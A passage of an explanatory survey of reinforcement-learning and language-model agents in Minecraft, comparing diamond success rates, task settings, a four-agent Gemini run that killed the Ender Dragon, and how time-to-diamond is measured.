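Random play almost never leads to a diamond, so the agent also earns points the first time it obtains each item along the way. A log is worth 1 point, planks 2, a stick and a crafting table 4 each, a wooden pickaxe 8, stone 16, a furnace and a stone pickaxe 32 each, iron ore 64, an iron ingot 128, an iron pickaxe 256 and the diamond 1,024. An episode that reaches the iron pickaxe earns 547 points in total, about as many as 50 episodes that stop at the crafting table with 11 points each, so the average score is a poor measure of how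 often an agent reaches a given item.

The organisers wanted methods that learn from few attempts. In the final round, they retrained every agent from random weights, with at most 8 million steps, or about 110 hours of play. They also changed the game's textures so teams couldn't tailor an agent to the graphics.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond. The winning agent averaged 61.6 points over 100 episodes. An agent that collected stone and made a furnace in every episode, but got no further, would average 67. In its best episode, the winner reached the second-to-last prerequisite for a diamond, which is the iron ingot in the order of the rewards.

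Human recordings seem to have helped a lot. The second-place team trained its agent only on these recordings and averaged 42.4 points. The ninth-place team used PPO with no human data and averaged 7.9, little more than the 7 points awarded for a log, planks and a crafting table.

*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) kept the same main task, and *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reviews a contest in which the diamond was still the goal. Baker and colleagues report that by 2022 some agents with simplified actions were finding diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) still uses the task, with the same small image, single-action crafting and 15-minute limit.

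### Video PreTraining

The internet has a huge amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, then used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring a past action is much easier than deciding what to do next, because the later frames show the result. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it hadn't trained on.

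The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained a second network to predict the player's next action from past frames alone, a form of imitation called behavioural cloning. This agent could chop down trees and make planks, but it made about one crafting table every five hours, while the paid players made more than five an hour.

The agent reached the diamond after two more stages of training. It continued imitation learning on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of new games, then trained with reinforcement learning in ten-minute episodes. It played roughly 1.4 million of these episodes, or more than 25 years of play.

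It had no simplified actions at any stage. The table compares its success rates with those of people who were also trying to make a diamond pickaxe:

| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent did better than the human players up to the first diamond and much worse after it. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, and the agent made one in only about an eighth of the episodes in which it found a diamond, compared with about four fifths for the human players. The agent's rates come from a single training run because the experiment was too expensive to repeat.

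Each stage of training was necessary. An agent that began reinforcement learning with random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that began from the general imitator, without extra training on video of newly started games, learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace but never smelted an ingot.

The agent also needed a penalty for drifting too far from the behaviour it had imitated. Without it, the agent learned to get logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, and then stopped improving. Baker and colleagues suggest that it forgot skills it would need later before they could earn any reward. Its imitation training included people using furnaces, for example, but a furnace is no use to an agent still learning to collect wood.

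### DreamerV3, without human data

DreamerV3 learned to reach the diamond without recordings of human play. Hafner and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) used the same settings as in Crafter and their other test environments. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, which took nine days on one graphics processor. Baker and colleagues used 720 graphics processors for nine days in their main imitation stage alone.

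Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents with DreamerV3, and all ten found at least one diamond during training. None of the agents they trained with three other reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA) found one. But at the end of training, the DreamerV3 agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

These two results are compatible because each agent played many episodes. An agent that found diamonds in a steady 0.4% of episodes would have a 98% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 episodes, and 100 million steps allow for at least 2,700 episodes. Finding a diamond once in training shows that an algorithm can discover the whole chain of steps, but not that the trained agent can repeat it reliably.

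DreamerV3 obtained items lower in the hierarchy much more reliably. It received 1 point for each of the same 12 items as in the competition, plus tiny adjustments for health, and averaged 9.1 points. IMPALA averaged 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. DreamerV3 therefore averaged only about two more items per episode than the next best algorithm, a much smaller gap than "ten out of ten" against "none" suggests.

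### Dreamer 4, without practice in the game

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained their agent, Dreamer 4, without any practice in the real game. It learned only from 2,541 hours of the recordings that Baker and colleagues had paid for. They wanted a method that could suit robots, because a partly trained robot can do damage while it learns.

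Training has three stages. In the first, a world model learns from the recorded video and actions. The model is accurate enough for a person to play inside it. One player completed 14 of 16 short tasks there, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model tested.

In the second stage, the agent learns to imitate the recorded players, and a reward model learns to recognise when a subtask such as mining iron ore is complete. In the third stage, the agent practises on imagined sequences, as DreamerV3 does, but each sequence starts from a moment in the human recordings, and the reward model scores it. As in Baker and colleagues' work, a penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour it learned by imitation.

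The researchers then tested the agent in the real game, where it used a keyboard and mouse, in 1,000 one-hour episodes. They also tested four agents trained only by imitation. The first was Baker and colleagues' imitator, further trained on early play. The other three learned from the paid players' recordings. One of these started from random weights, one from Google's Gemma 3 model for text and images, and one from Dreamer 4's world model.

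| Item | Baker and colleagues' imitator | From random weights | From Gemma 3 | From the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 65.3% | 95.7% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Stick | 52.6% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
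| Cobblestone | 6.9% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 0% | 16.2% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns show the effect of practice in imagination. This practice makes no real difference up to the stone pickaxe, where imitation already works, but it raises the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven episodes, and the same agent without this practice found none. If both had the same true rate, all seven successes would come from Dreamer 4 less than 1% of the time.

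The first column shows Baker and colleagues' agent before reinforcement learning, so Dreamer 4 didn't outperform the version trained with it, which finds diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes. Hafner and colleagues also say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than the imitator, but they count 270,000 hours of online video. Baker and colleagues trained on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, which makes the ratio about 28.

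Dreamer 4 gets a diamond in only about one in 40 of the episodes in which it gets an iron pickaxe, compared with roughly a quarter for Baker and colleagues' final agent. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, since the successful episodes reached the iron pickaxe after 13 minutes on average. Baker and colleagues' agent had 1.4 million episodes in which to learn how to search for diamonds, whereas Dreamer 4 had only the searches in its recordings. Yi and colleagues found that language-model agents that act through programs also fail to get from an iron pickaxe to a diamond in many runs.

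During the test, Dreamer 4 follows a fixed list of 25 instructions, which begins with mining ten logs and crafting 20 planks and ends with mining diamonds. Because the list gives the order of the steps and the quantities, Dreamer 4 doesn't have to work out a plan. The instructions include crafting a new table for each stage, so the agent never needs to find its way back to an old one.

With these instructions, agents that imitate from the world model made a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 16.9%. Without them, the rates were 38.4% and 0.1%. Part of the difference may be that an agent without instructions has no indication that it should look for diamonds. Still, the researchers did much of the planning, so Dreamer 4's success rates mainly measure its ability to carry out a plan.

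### How changes to the task affect the diamond rate

The four main versions of the task differ in several ways that make a diamond easier or harder to get:

| Feature | MineRL competition, 2019 | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Crafting | Single action | Mouse, in menus | Single action | Mouse, in menus |
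| Block breaking | Normal | Normal | Faster | Normal |
| Input | Image and inventory | Image | Image, inventory, health and items obtained so far | Image |
| Reward | First of each item, 1 to 1,024 points | Each item up to a set quantity, more for later items | First of each item, 1 point | Each completed subtask, in imagined play |
| Diamond at least once in training | Unclear | Yes | All ten agents | No practice in the game |
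| Episodes with a diamond | 0% | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Episodes with a diamond pickaxe | Not part of the task | 2.5% | Not part of the task | Not part of the task |

**Faster block breaking** helps agents that choose each action partly at random. At normal speed, breaking a log takes 60 attacks in a row. An agent with a 99% chance of attacking at each step completes them in only 55% of attempts, and an agent with a 95% chance does so in 5%. Faster breaking also lets the agent dig through more rock before time runs out, which should help most in the search for diamonds. The size of the effect is unknown because Hafner and colleagues don't report a diamond rate at normal speed.

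Single-action crafting lets an untrained agent discover a recipe by accident, since it only has to choose the right action while holding the ingredients. It is far less likely to drag items into the right slots by chance. The benefit is probably much smaller for an agent that has learned from people. Dreamer 4 crafts in menus and gets logs in 99.1% of episodes and planks in 98.9%, so it almost never fails to make planks once it has logs.

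According to *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026), many widely used Minecraft simulators simplify the game further by giving the agent its coordinates or the contents of nearby blocks, and by letting it equip or place an item with a single action.

**A longer time limit** gives the same agent more chances to find a diamond. Baker and colleagues note that people often need more than 10,000 actions to find one after making an iron pickaxe, which is over eight minutes, or most of an episode in their experiment. Their agent would presumably find more diamonds in an hour. Dreamer 4 would find few or none in ten minutes, because its successful episodes took 21 minutes on average.

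The rules for ending an episode also affect results. The MineRL competition and DreamerV3 end it when the player dies. Baker and colleagues let the agent respawn near its starting point without its items and try again if time remains. The original MineRL environment also ended an episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, sometimes before the diamond reached its inventory. Hafner and colleagues removed this rule because many successful episodes went unrewarded. The change raises the recorded diamond rate and gives the agent more rewarded successes to learn from.

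**Milestone rewards** make the chain learnable by giving the agent feedback long before its first diamond. They show which items matter, and some also reveal how many are needed. DreamerV3 gets a point for its first iron ingot and has to discover that an iron pickaxe needs three. Baker and colleagues reward up to three ingots and up to 11 cobblestones, exactly enough for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, so their reward reveals part of the recipes. They also set no limit on rewards for diamonds, which encourages the agent to keep mining after the first.

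Such rewards can also mislead an agent. Once it has made a wooden pickaxe, its quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a table to make the next item, the stone pickaxe, so it would do better to pick the table up first. Baker and colleagues describe this as a case in which the best way to get one reward makes the next harder to learn.

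### Models that join language, vision and action

The agent that started from Gemma 3 is a vision-language-action model, which is a model that has learned from text and images and is then trained further to output actions. In Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's test, starting from Gemma 3 instead of random weights raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 11.2%. Starting instead from a model that had learned to predict Minecraft video gave a rate of 16.9%, even though Gemma 3 had trained on far more data.

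Most recent work on these models tests separate tasks instead of the whole route to a diamond. *OpenHA* compares ways of representing actions, from raw mouse and keyboard input to more abstract commands, and starts each task in a new world. One OpenHA model, which goes directly from the screen to actions, scores between 30% and 40% on each of embodied, menu and combat tasks. OpenHA's 2026 successors, *GROW* and *GameWAM*, also use separate tasks, so none of the three papers gives a diamond rate.

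Two other studies address problems that arise when an agent has to link such tasks together. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a single model to use several kinds of action, including raw keyboard and mouse control. It notes that an agent making an advanced item such as a diamond sword typically gets no feedback until the end. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* studies how an agent following a list of instructions switches between subtasks. To know when it has finished one, the agent must judge from the screen, without access to the game's records.

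*SIMA 2* (2025) tests whether skills from other games carry over to Minecraft. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays many three-dimensional games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and Minecraft was not among the games it trained on. It outperformed SIMA 1 on selected tasks from Fan and colleagues' MineDojo, but SIMA 1 completed only two types of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider, and neither is a step towards a diamond. The developers suggest that SIMA 2's initial ability in unfamiliar games is approaching that of a person playing them for the first time. Dreamer 4, by contrast, depends on thousands of hours of recordings from Minecraft itself.

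## How far do language-model agents get in Minecraft?

Language-model agents can now finish Minecraft. In October 2026, four agents running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had iron tools after 14 minutes and diamonds within two hours, and killed the Ender Dragon after 27 hours. In 2023, diamonds were still hard to get. One well-known agent found them in fewer than 1% of games, though others did much better with ready-made routines for mining and crafting.

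A language model is too slow to choose a key press 20 times a second, so another component has to carry out its plans. For this, early designs used either a neural network trained on human play or programs that call ready-made routines.

### A planner with a learned controller

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, present an agent called DEPS. A language model makes the plans, and a separate network, the controller, moves the character. The controller, trained by imitation, receives the screen image, the player's position and direction, and the types of the adjacent blocks, then picks one of 42 actions. It has a repertoire of 262 goals, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace.

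DEPS works towards a diamond in a loop:

1. The language model writes a plan in the style of a short program. Each line gives a subgoal, the quantity, the materials and the tool.
2. If several subgoals are possible at once, another trained network, the selector, estimates how many steps each would take from the current position, and the agent starts with the quickest.
3. The controller plays until it reaches the subgoal or fails.
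4. After a failure, software describes the inventory and surroundings in words. The language model explains the failure, for instance that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, and writes a new plan.

DEPS attempted 71 tasks, at least 30 times each. It found a diamond in 0.59% of runs, each lasting at most 12,000 steps, or ten minutes. (This rate implies at least 169 runs, since one success in 30 would be 3.3%.) Five other language-model planning methods never found a diamond with the same controller.

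The controller was the main obstacle. The researchers say DEPS would get a diamond in 60% of runs with a perfect controller. The real controller mined a piece of oak wood in 39% of 30-second attempts, and three pieces of iron ore, enough for an iron pickaxe, in 16% of attempts lasting two and a half minutes. Given an iron pickaxe and ten minutes, it found a diamond 35% of the time. Multiplying the rates for iron ore and diamond gives 5.6%, without counting failures with wood, crafting or smelting.

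Revising plans also raised the success rate. On a group of seven iron tools, including the pickaxe, DEPS succeeded in 0.5% of runs with its first plan alone, 1.9% with up to five revisions, and 13.8% with as many revisions as fitted into the model's input. Switching to GPT-4, a better language model, raised the rate from 0.5% to 4.9% when the agent had to follow its first plan, but only from 13.8% to 16.2% in the full system. The full system's success rate is therefore a poor measure of which language model plans better.

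The same group's next agent, *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), adds a memory of plans that worked. The agent reasons backwards from its task to the subgoals it needs, then looks for earlier successes with the same subgoals in similar-looking surroundings. The language model uses these as examples when it writes a new plan. Before acting, it works through the plan and predicts the inventory after each step, which can reveal, for example, that the agent would go underground without enough wood and have to climb back up for more. The agent can also propose practice tasks for itself, and several copies can play in parallel to fill the memory, all without changing the language model's weights.

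JARVIS-1 made a diamond pickaxe in 6% of runs in one comparison and up to 12.5% in another, while Baker and colleagues' trained policy made one in 2.5%. JARVIS-1's researchers use the higher figure when they say it is five times as reliable. However, JARVIS-1 succeeds more often in longer games, and Baker and colleagues' figure comes from ten-minute games, so extra time may account for part of the difference.

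*Optimus-1* (2024) continues this design with a two-part memory. The planner uses a graph of knowledge about the game to break up a long task, and a separate component uses a store of past experience to judge how the current attempt is going. Adding this memory improved the performance of several language models by a factor of two to six. The paper describes the agent's abilities on long tasks as close to those of human players.

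### Programs and scripted actions

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, avoid the controller problem by having GPT-4 write JavaScript programs for Mineflayer. Their agent, Voyager, receives text and no images. Its general goal is to discover as many different things as possible, so it also has to choose its own tasks:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task from the agent's inventory, surroundings, and record of successes and failures.
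2. The software searches a library of the agent's earlier programs and retrieves the five most relevant.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can call these earlier ones.
4. The program runs in the game and returns error messages and reports such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks".
5. A second GPT-4 instance checks whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
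6. Successful programs go into the library.

GPT-4 writes some of the code, but people supplied functions that mine a named block, craft or smelt an item, kill a creature, and explore until the character finds something. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not cheat" and limits block searches to a distance of 32 blocks.

Voyager had three runs, each with up to 160 rounds of prompting. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three, after an average of 6, 11 and 21 rounds, and a diamond tool in one, after 102. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent adapted for comparison, also made iron tools in all three runs but took 135 rounds on average, and it never made a diamond tool. Voyager without its skill library never made one either, but the difference between one success in three and none in three could easily be due to chance.

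Voyager did much better when it had a specific goal. In a second test, it started with an empty inventory in a new world, kept the library from its earlier play, and had 50 rounds to make a diamond pickaxe. It succeeded in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two out of three. In the first test, Voyager spent many of its 160 rounds on other discoveries, so the single diamond tool it made there understates what it could do.

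Two features of the setup made Voyager's task easier. A character that died came back nearby with all its items, so it lost little more than time if it fell into lava. The software also picked up the crafting table and furnace after each program, so the character couldn't leave them behind.

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2023) gives a language model a fixed set of scripted actions such as "explore", "approach", "mine", "dig down" and "craft". It also supplies the game's recipes and text from the Minecraft Wiki, including the depth at which diamonds are common. The model looks up the materials and tools an item requires, then does the same for each of those, until it reaches things that need no preparation. This produces a tree of subgoals, which the agent completes from the bottom up. For each subgoal, the model writes a list of scripted actions, reads a report on which ones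 succeeded, and revises the rest. It summarises successful lists for later use.

Zhu and colleagues' agent obtained a diamond in roughly two thirds of its runs, 47.5 percentage points above the previous best of about 20%. Across all its runs, it obtained all 262 items in the Overworld, Minecraft's main dimension, compared with 78 for earlier agents. Zhu and colleagues present the result as evidence that language models are more capable than reinforcement-learning controllers. But their agent used scripts for the part of the task that those controllers find hardest, and it had a reference work to help where language models sometimes make mistakes.

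With a ready-made library of scripted skills, the agent in *Odyssey* (2024) obtained a diamond within five minutes in 21.7% of attempts and within ten minutes in 92.5%.

| Agent | What carries out the plan | Runs | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | Learned controller | At least 169 | 10 minutes | Diamond in 0.59% |
| JARVIS-1 | Learned controller | Unclear | Unclear | Diamond pickaxe in 6%, up to 12.5% |
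| Voyager, exploring freely | Programs | 3 | 160 rounds | Diamond tool in one run |
| Voyager, asked for a diamond pickaxe | Programs | 3 | 50 rounds | Diamond pickaxe in all three |
| Ghost in the Minecraft | Scripted actions | Unclear | Unclear | Diamond in about two thirds |
| *Odyssey*'s skill library | Ready-made programs | Unclear | 10 minutes | Diamond in 92.5% |

These results can't be used to rank language models or planning methods, because the agents differed in how they acted and how long they had. The difficulty setting is unclear for all of them, and whether a character kept its items after dying is clear only for Voyager. Still, the gap between DEPS, which used a learned controller, and the agents with working scripts is too large for these details to explain. By 2024, an agent with good scripts could get a diamond in most games.

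### Four Gemini agents kill the dragon

Voyager had a prompt that steered its choice of tasks, a set of human-written functions, and a character that never lost its items. The Gemini 4 Argon run did without most of this help. Faldor and colleagues gave their agents the standard Mineflayer library with its pathfinding plugin, which plans walking routes around obstacles, but added no recipes, strategy or Minecraft routines of their own.

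Four copies of a general-purpose coding agent each controlled one player. Each copy had its own cloud machine, with the tools it uses for software work, and a memory that it could partly share with the others. The agents communicated through the game's chat. They received one paragraph of instructions about the game. Their goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon by any means within the rules of survival mode, and they could decide how to divide the work. They were also given more general instructions to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, record lessons and report honestly. A fifth agent, which did not play, watched for cheating.

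The world was a random one, on Easy difficulty and with cheat commands disabled. Researchers could stop the run at any time but did not intervene. The main events were:

| Event | Time since the first program |
|---|---|
| Iron tools | 14 minutes |
| Portal to the Nether lit | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| Fifteen ender pearls stored in a chest | About 5½ hours |
| Position of the stronghold calculated | 10 hours 46 minutes |
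| Portal to the End lit | 13 hours 17 minutes |
| An agent realises that crystals are healing the dragon | About 21 hours |
| Last of the ten crystals destroyed | 26 hours 35 minutes |
| Dragon killed | 27 hours 14 minutes |

After ten minutes, one agent proposed a division of labour, and another replied with a different plan within a minute. One agent then looked for food and beds, one went underground for diamonds, one smelted iron and made tools, and one prepared the portal. The team had diamonds within two hours. It was also lucky that its world had a village with food and 55 blocks of lava, which the agents needed to make obsidian.

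Progress then became much slower. Three players built shelters two blocks high to collect ender pearls. Endermen teleport towards a player who looks at them, but they are too tall to fit under the roof, so the players could attack from inside. Bringing blaze powder home took more than six hours. One player burned to death carrying twelve portions, and a fireball destroyed another pile of items on the ground.

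To find the stronghold, an agent threw two Eyes of Ender from different places. Its program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds, drew a straight line through each flight, and calculated where the lines crossed. They crossed 1.3 kilometres from the village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

Characters in this run dropped their items when they died. One player drowned while carrying all twelve eyes, and two agents told a third the eyes' exact location and when they would vanish. The third agent picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare. Under Voyager's rule on death, the eyes would have stayed in the player's inventory and the team would not have needed to recover them.

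The fight with the dragon took almost 14 hours, about half the run, and the dragon killed the players 69 times. More than seven hours after the team lit the portal, one agent pointed out that crystals on the pillars were restoring the dragon's health, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. Guides to Minecraft explain the crystals, and Gemini 4 Argon has extensive knowledge of the game from its training, so the agents probably took this long because they failed to use what the model had already learned. The player who landed the final blow had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

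The four agents wrote 2,783 programs before the win, and 22% of these ended in an error. Their characters died 605 times, or about once per player every 11 minutes, mostly to monsters. The agents exchanged only 229 chat messages, but they also shared code. For example, nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a fault in how Mineflayer handles crafting, and a function that avoids the fault appears in 655 of the programs.

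The players made roughly 24,000 model calls and generated about 16 million output tokens. This cost around $520 at the model's introductory list price, or $1,040 at its standard price. These figures exclude the agent that only watched.

### Limits of the result

The agents had more information about the world than a human player would. Mineflayer reports the blocks and creatures nearby, including ore behind solid rock, and even the dragon's internal state, which the agents read to find out what it was about to do. Yi and colleagues have measured how much such hidden game state improves results. Faldor and colleagues write that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

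Another stated limit is the agents' prior knowledge. The run tests whether they can turn what they know about Minecraft and Mineflayer into working programs and teamwork over a whole day, not whether they can learn an unfamiliar game. The agents also had a web search tool. None of their programs contacted a website, and neither the programs nor the chat messages mentioned one, but this is only indirect evidence about whether they searched the web outside the game.

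Playing on Easy also helped, because monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger can't kill a player. There were 605 deaths even on Easy, so the team might have needed far longer on a harder setting. The server restarted six times, each time from a save no more than five minutes old.

The most important limit is that this was a single run. It was the first one the researchers launched, so they didn't select it from a series of failures. But a team that kills the dragon only 20% of the time could also have done so on its first attempt, so we can't tell from one run how often the team would succeed.

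The agents' time is also hard to compare with human times. The website HowLongToBeat gives a median of 45 hours for people to finish the game, and the speed record for a random world is under seven minutes. The agents took 27 hours, but four of them were playing, for a total of 109 hours of play.

### Two earlier dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues describe their run as the first in which AI agents completed Minecraft on their own using only the standard library, without a world chosen in advance or other game-specific tools written by people. These qualifications matter, because they also cite two community projects that had recently reported killing the dragon from start to finish:

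| Run | Agents | Help with playing | World | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Bengineering, September 2026 | One, using Claude Opus 5 | 37 high-level Minecraft tools | Unclear | Normal |
| Malde, 2026 | A planner with a second model that selects actions | The action-selection model | Fixed, known from speedrunning | Peaceful |
| Faldor and colleagues, October 2026 | Four, using Gemini 4 Argon | Standard library and pathfinding plugin | Random | Easy |

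The Claude Opus 5 agent played on a harder setting than the Gemini agents, and it played alone, while they had teammates who could recover their items. But the Claude agent could call tools designed for Minecraft, and the Gemini agents had to write such routines themselves. Nobody has run either model under the other's conditions, so we can't tell which achievement was more demanding or which model plays better.

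Malde's run had the most favourable conditions. Peaceful difficulty removes nearly all monsters, the main cause of death for the Gemini team. A fixed world lets designers prepare for its layout, and speedrunners pick worlds where important places are easy to reach. The run is therefore weaker evidence about how an agent would cope in a new world.

### What the diamond can still test

Until recently, finding a diamond was a sensible end point for research. Scientific American reported in an article about DreamerV3 that expert players take 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond. Jeff Clune, who had worked on Baker and colleagues' agent, named killing the Ender Dragon as an even bigger target for AI. Fan and colleagues had called that task a moonshot in 2022.

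For a strong agent that acts through programs, getting a diamond is now an early milestone. The Gemini team spent 94% of its time on the stages after the Nether portal. A test that ended with the first diamond would have missed the lost blaze powder, the search for the stronghold and the dragon fight. An agent that could go no further than the diamond would also get a full score on such a test.

Although agents can reach a diamond early, in many of Yi and colleagues' runs they never got from the iron pickaxe to a diamond. The diamond rate is therefore still a useful measure of how often a single agent gets that far within a fixed time. It is even more useful for policies that play from the screen, because the best of them find a diamond in only about a fifth of episodes.

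Later milestones can better distinguish agents that usually get the diamond. For example, an agent that activates the End portal has gone measurably further than one that stops at the Nether, even if both found diamonds at the same time. Later milestones also require skills that the first diamond hardly requires, such as fighting in the Nether, carrying irreplaceable items over long distances, and changing a strategy that has failed for hours.

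Agents that reach the same milestone can differ in reliability. The agents in the Gemini run won, but they died 605 times and some of their programs failed, so their play was far from dependable. Another team might kill the dragon with 20 deaths and lose few of its items, but a score based only on the furthest milestone would rate the two teams equally. Repeated runs in different worlds would also show how often a team wins.

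The number of model calls is informative for a similar reason. An agent can make up for poor decisions with more attempts, so two agents may reach the same point with very different numbers of calls. Reporting the calls and tokens used to reach each milestone would show this more clearly than the total price, which also depends on what the developer charges.

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) also tests abilities outside the tool hierarchy. It gives agents 723 instructions to build structures such as arched bridges, domes and houses with a given number of rooms, and checks the results by fixed rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro met between 50% and 56% of the requirements for shape, while people met 99% on a smaller set of 25 tasks. On structural stability, measured in a physics simulation, the models scored between 43% and 57%, and people scored 94%.

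The models in that comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the tasks involve hardly any of the searching and mining needed to get a diamond, so an agent that gets one every time could still be unable to build a stable bridge.

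## What does time-to-diamond measure, and how many runs does it take to know?

Time-to-diamond is the time an agent takes to get its first diamond. It can distinguish between two agents that both find diamonds in nearly every run, which a success rate can't do. But researchers measure the time in different ways, failed runs have no diamond time, and many published results come from so few runs that luck could explain them.

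### The clocks

| Clock | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | The agent's actions | How much each action does |
| Game ticks | Simulated time | Thinking time, if the game pauses |
| Real time | Everything from the start to the diamond | Whether a delay comes from the agent or from slow hardware |
| Model calls | The model's decisions | How long the model thinks before each one |
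| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | How long the character spends walking and digging |
| Money | The bill for those tokens | Price changes that have nothing to do with the agent |
| Training steps | Practice before the test | How fast the finished agent plays |

The Gemini team's run lasted 27 hours of real time, or about 81 Minecraft days (1.9 million ticks). Faldor and colleagues report that the four players' models processed about 1.35 billion input tokens in that time, more than 80 times their output. Each call averaged roughly 56,000 input tokens because it included much of the model's history again. A cache supplied 91% of the input tokens at a lower price. The bill was about $520, or about $810 including the agent that watched for cheating and a day of activity after the win.

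Steps convert directly into time only if every action takes one tick. Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4's diamond task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which is about 17 minutes of play. Even for agents that act once per tick, published steps and times don't always match. The agent in *Optimus-1* takes 20 steps a second, which fits its averages of 23,020 steps and 1,151 seconds for diamond tasks. For iron tasks, it averages 6,018 steps and 651 seconds, but at that rate 6,018 steps should take only 301 seconds.

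Training time is easy to confuse with the time an agent takes to find a diamond in a single game. Scientific American's article on DreamerV3 reports that the agent took about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, and that expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. But the nine days cover all of the agent's training, while the human figure covers one game by someone who already knows how to play. Neither number shows how quickly DreamerV3 finds a diamond once trained.

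### When the game pauses

Minecraft kept running while the Gemini agents were thinking, so night could fall and monsters could attack before they acted again. Each agent had a program running only about 40% of the time, and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program. In a live game, the same model gets more done before dark when it runs on faster hardware.

Yi and colleagues pause the world between tool calls, so a model uses no game time while it thinks. A lone player who had a program running for 40% of a 27-hour session would use only about 11 hours of game time.

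Pausing the game makes the result independent of hardware speed, which is useful for comparing the quality of models' decisions. It also makes the task easier, because no monster can arrive while the agent is still writing code. A model that thinks for longer may find a diamond in fewer ticks but more real time, so a study that pauses the game should report real time or tokens as well as ticks.

### How long people take

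Rough estimates of how long skilled players take to get a diamond differ by a factor of two. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) states that experienced players take less than 15 minutes, while *Scientific American* gives 20 to 30 minutes for experts.

In recorded games, practised people also fail quite often. The paid players in Baker and colleagues' study took a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table, 1.2 minutes to make wooden tools and 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. Fewer than half made a diamond pickaxe in 20-minute games, so the median time for that is more than 20 minutes. They found a diamond in only 15% of episodes, a figure that appears to cover the first ten minutes.

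For *Optimus-1*, ten volunteers with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience tried each task ten times. On seven diamond tasks, which include making diamond tools, they succeeded within a 30-minute limit in 17% of attempts, and the successful attempts took 12.4 minutes on average. In these attempts, diamonds were much more likely to generate than in the normal game.

Yi and colleagues tested thirty volunteers who knew the basic rules of Minecraft on the last part of the route. The volunteers controlled the game with the same tools as the language models. They started in a cave with an iron pickaxe and supplies, and had 15 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Twenty-two succeeded and eight ran out of time.

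A practised player who starts with nothing probably needs 15 to 30 minutes to find a diamond in a typical world, and may well not find one in that time.

### Runs without a diamond time

When a run reaches the time limit without a diamond, we know only that getting one would have taken longer than the limit. Statisticians call such a run censored. Leaving censored runs out of the average can make an unreliable agent look fast.

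Suppose that two agents each play ten games with a 60-minute limit:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a diamond | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean time of the successful runs | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Mean time, counting each failure as 60 minutes | 44 minutes | 37.5 minutes |

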